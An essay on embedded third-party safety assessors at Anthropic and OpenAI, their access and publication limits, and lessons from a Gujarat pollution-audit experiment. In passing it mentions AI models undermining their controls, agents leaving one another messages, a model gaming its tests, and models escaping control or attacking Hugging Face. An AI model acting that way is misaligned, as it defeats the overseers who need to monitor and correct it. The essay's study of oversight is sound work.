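An outsider can verify that a company is doing its safety work properly, or do some of that work for the company. A consultant who tests whether the care home's monitoring centre catches falls is verifying, while the centre itself is doing the home's work. AI companies describe their assessors as verifiers. For example, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a September commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outsiders who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess the company's models.

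### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams.

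Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

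Anthropic doesn't pay METR. METR also doesn't take donations from AI companies or their staff, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less freedom. Anthropic admits that it approves reports from new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which raises doubts about whether it meets that standard.

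### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI used to keep much tighter control. The contracts excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different job. Of the four, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

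| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests, with OpenAI deciding on any further requests |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
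| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise.

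The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because it covers models like those behind the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). The team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just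 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

That last rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it weakens one of the main reasons for having assessors work on site. An assessor who heard over lunch about the messages that OpenAI's test agents left one another in June would have needed the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before writing about them.

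OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, and security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days for the same reason. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests don't work, because nobody outside can exploit that and customers would want to know.

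### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published its first big report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people had worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

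METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is believable, since a report on how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain things its competitors would like to copy. But readers have to take METR's word for the result. They had to take less on trust in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The comparison suggests that deeper access gives assessors more evidence they can't publish. It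 doesn't show that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the two reports addressed different questions.

METR's work was still useful. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

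The public got more from METR's short conclusion than TSB's board got before its move, because the people who wrote it had read the data and partly disagreed with the company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the best experiment on whether that matters, conducted at factories in western India.

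The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

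Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new rules, so the old system was more to blame for the false reports than the auditors were.

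The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements.

### What carries over to AI

AI assessors, like Gujarat's auditors, have a reason to please the companies that choose them. METR and Transluce reduce this problem by refusing payment, but their work is only worth reading if they have access, and a company can stop inviting them. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

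Anthropic likens its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR also lacks the leverage of a bank using its audit rights over a supplier, because the bank is a customer that can take its money elsewhere.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund run by a third party, which would choose the assessors and pay them properly. Assessors would no longer have to depend on donations, and the fund could afford far more than two and a half people.

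Assigning assessors at random would be harder for AI companies than it was in Gujarat, which had many audit firms able to sample a chimney, because only a few organisations can assess an advanced AI model. The developers also worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators discussed preventing anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would further shrink the pool of available assessors.

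The biggest difference is in what assessors can measure. A technician can repeat a particulate reading and compare it with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standard claims that anyone could check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may have learned to do well on the tests, a problem that honest auditors would not solve.

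Some checks can still be repeated, however. For example, two teams could separately search the same month of logs for cases where a model broke its instructions. Suppose one team finds 12 cases and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so its 10 cases are probably about half of the total, which would be around 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed roughly four. The true number could well be higher because some cases may be hard for anyone to spot, but even a rough estimate of what the assessors missed would be more than readers get now.

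Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could shut a plant down. An assessor at an AI company can usually do little except publish, so the limits on publication matter a great deal.

### When an audit becomes an excuse

Some people worry that a company will use an outside audit as a reason to do less itself. Its engineers may test less carefully if they expect METR to catch their mistakes, as the companies at Grenfell relied on one another. Its lawyers may also cite the assessor's report in court. Under ordinary negligence law, a favorable report from a respected assessor would help the company argue that it took reasonable care, even if the assessor had seen only what the company chose to show it.

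The best evidence against the first worry comes from Gujarat, where better audits made plants more careful because an honest report could get them into trouble. Courts and regulators can address the legal point by treating an audit as evidence about whether the company did its job, never as a substitute for doing it. They should ask what the assessor saw, what the company refused to show, and what it did about the findings. Part of this information will be public, because Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce also says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

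Most of OpenAI's arrangements are clearly verification. METR, for example, will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That is fine, and Goodfire may well know more about the subject than anyone at OpenAI. But OpenAI shouldn't count the work as an independent check, and somebody else should assess the monitoring that Goodfire helps to build.

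The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. It gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). On that wording, a company can't meet its commitment by hiring an auditor and leaving the safety work to the auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a standard to audit against.

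A developer also needs its own team for practical reasons. An assessor who reads a training run's logs in December can explain what went wrong in October, but someone on duty in October had to notice the alert and stop the run. Companies further down the deployment chain also can't rely on these assessments for their own checks. The assessors at OpenAI are studying deception and loss of control, not whether the care home's alarm can detect a resident lying on a dark bedroom floor.
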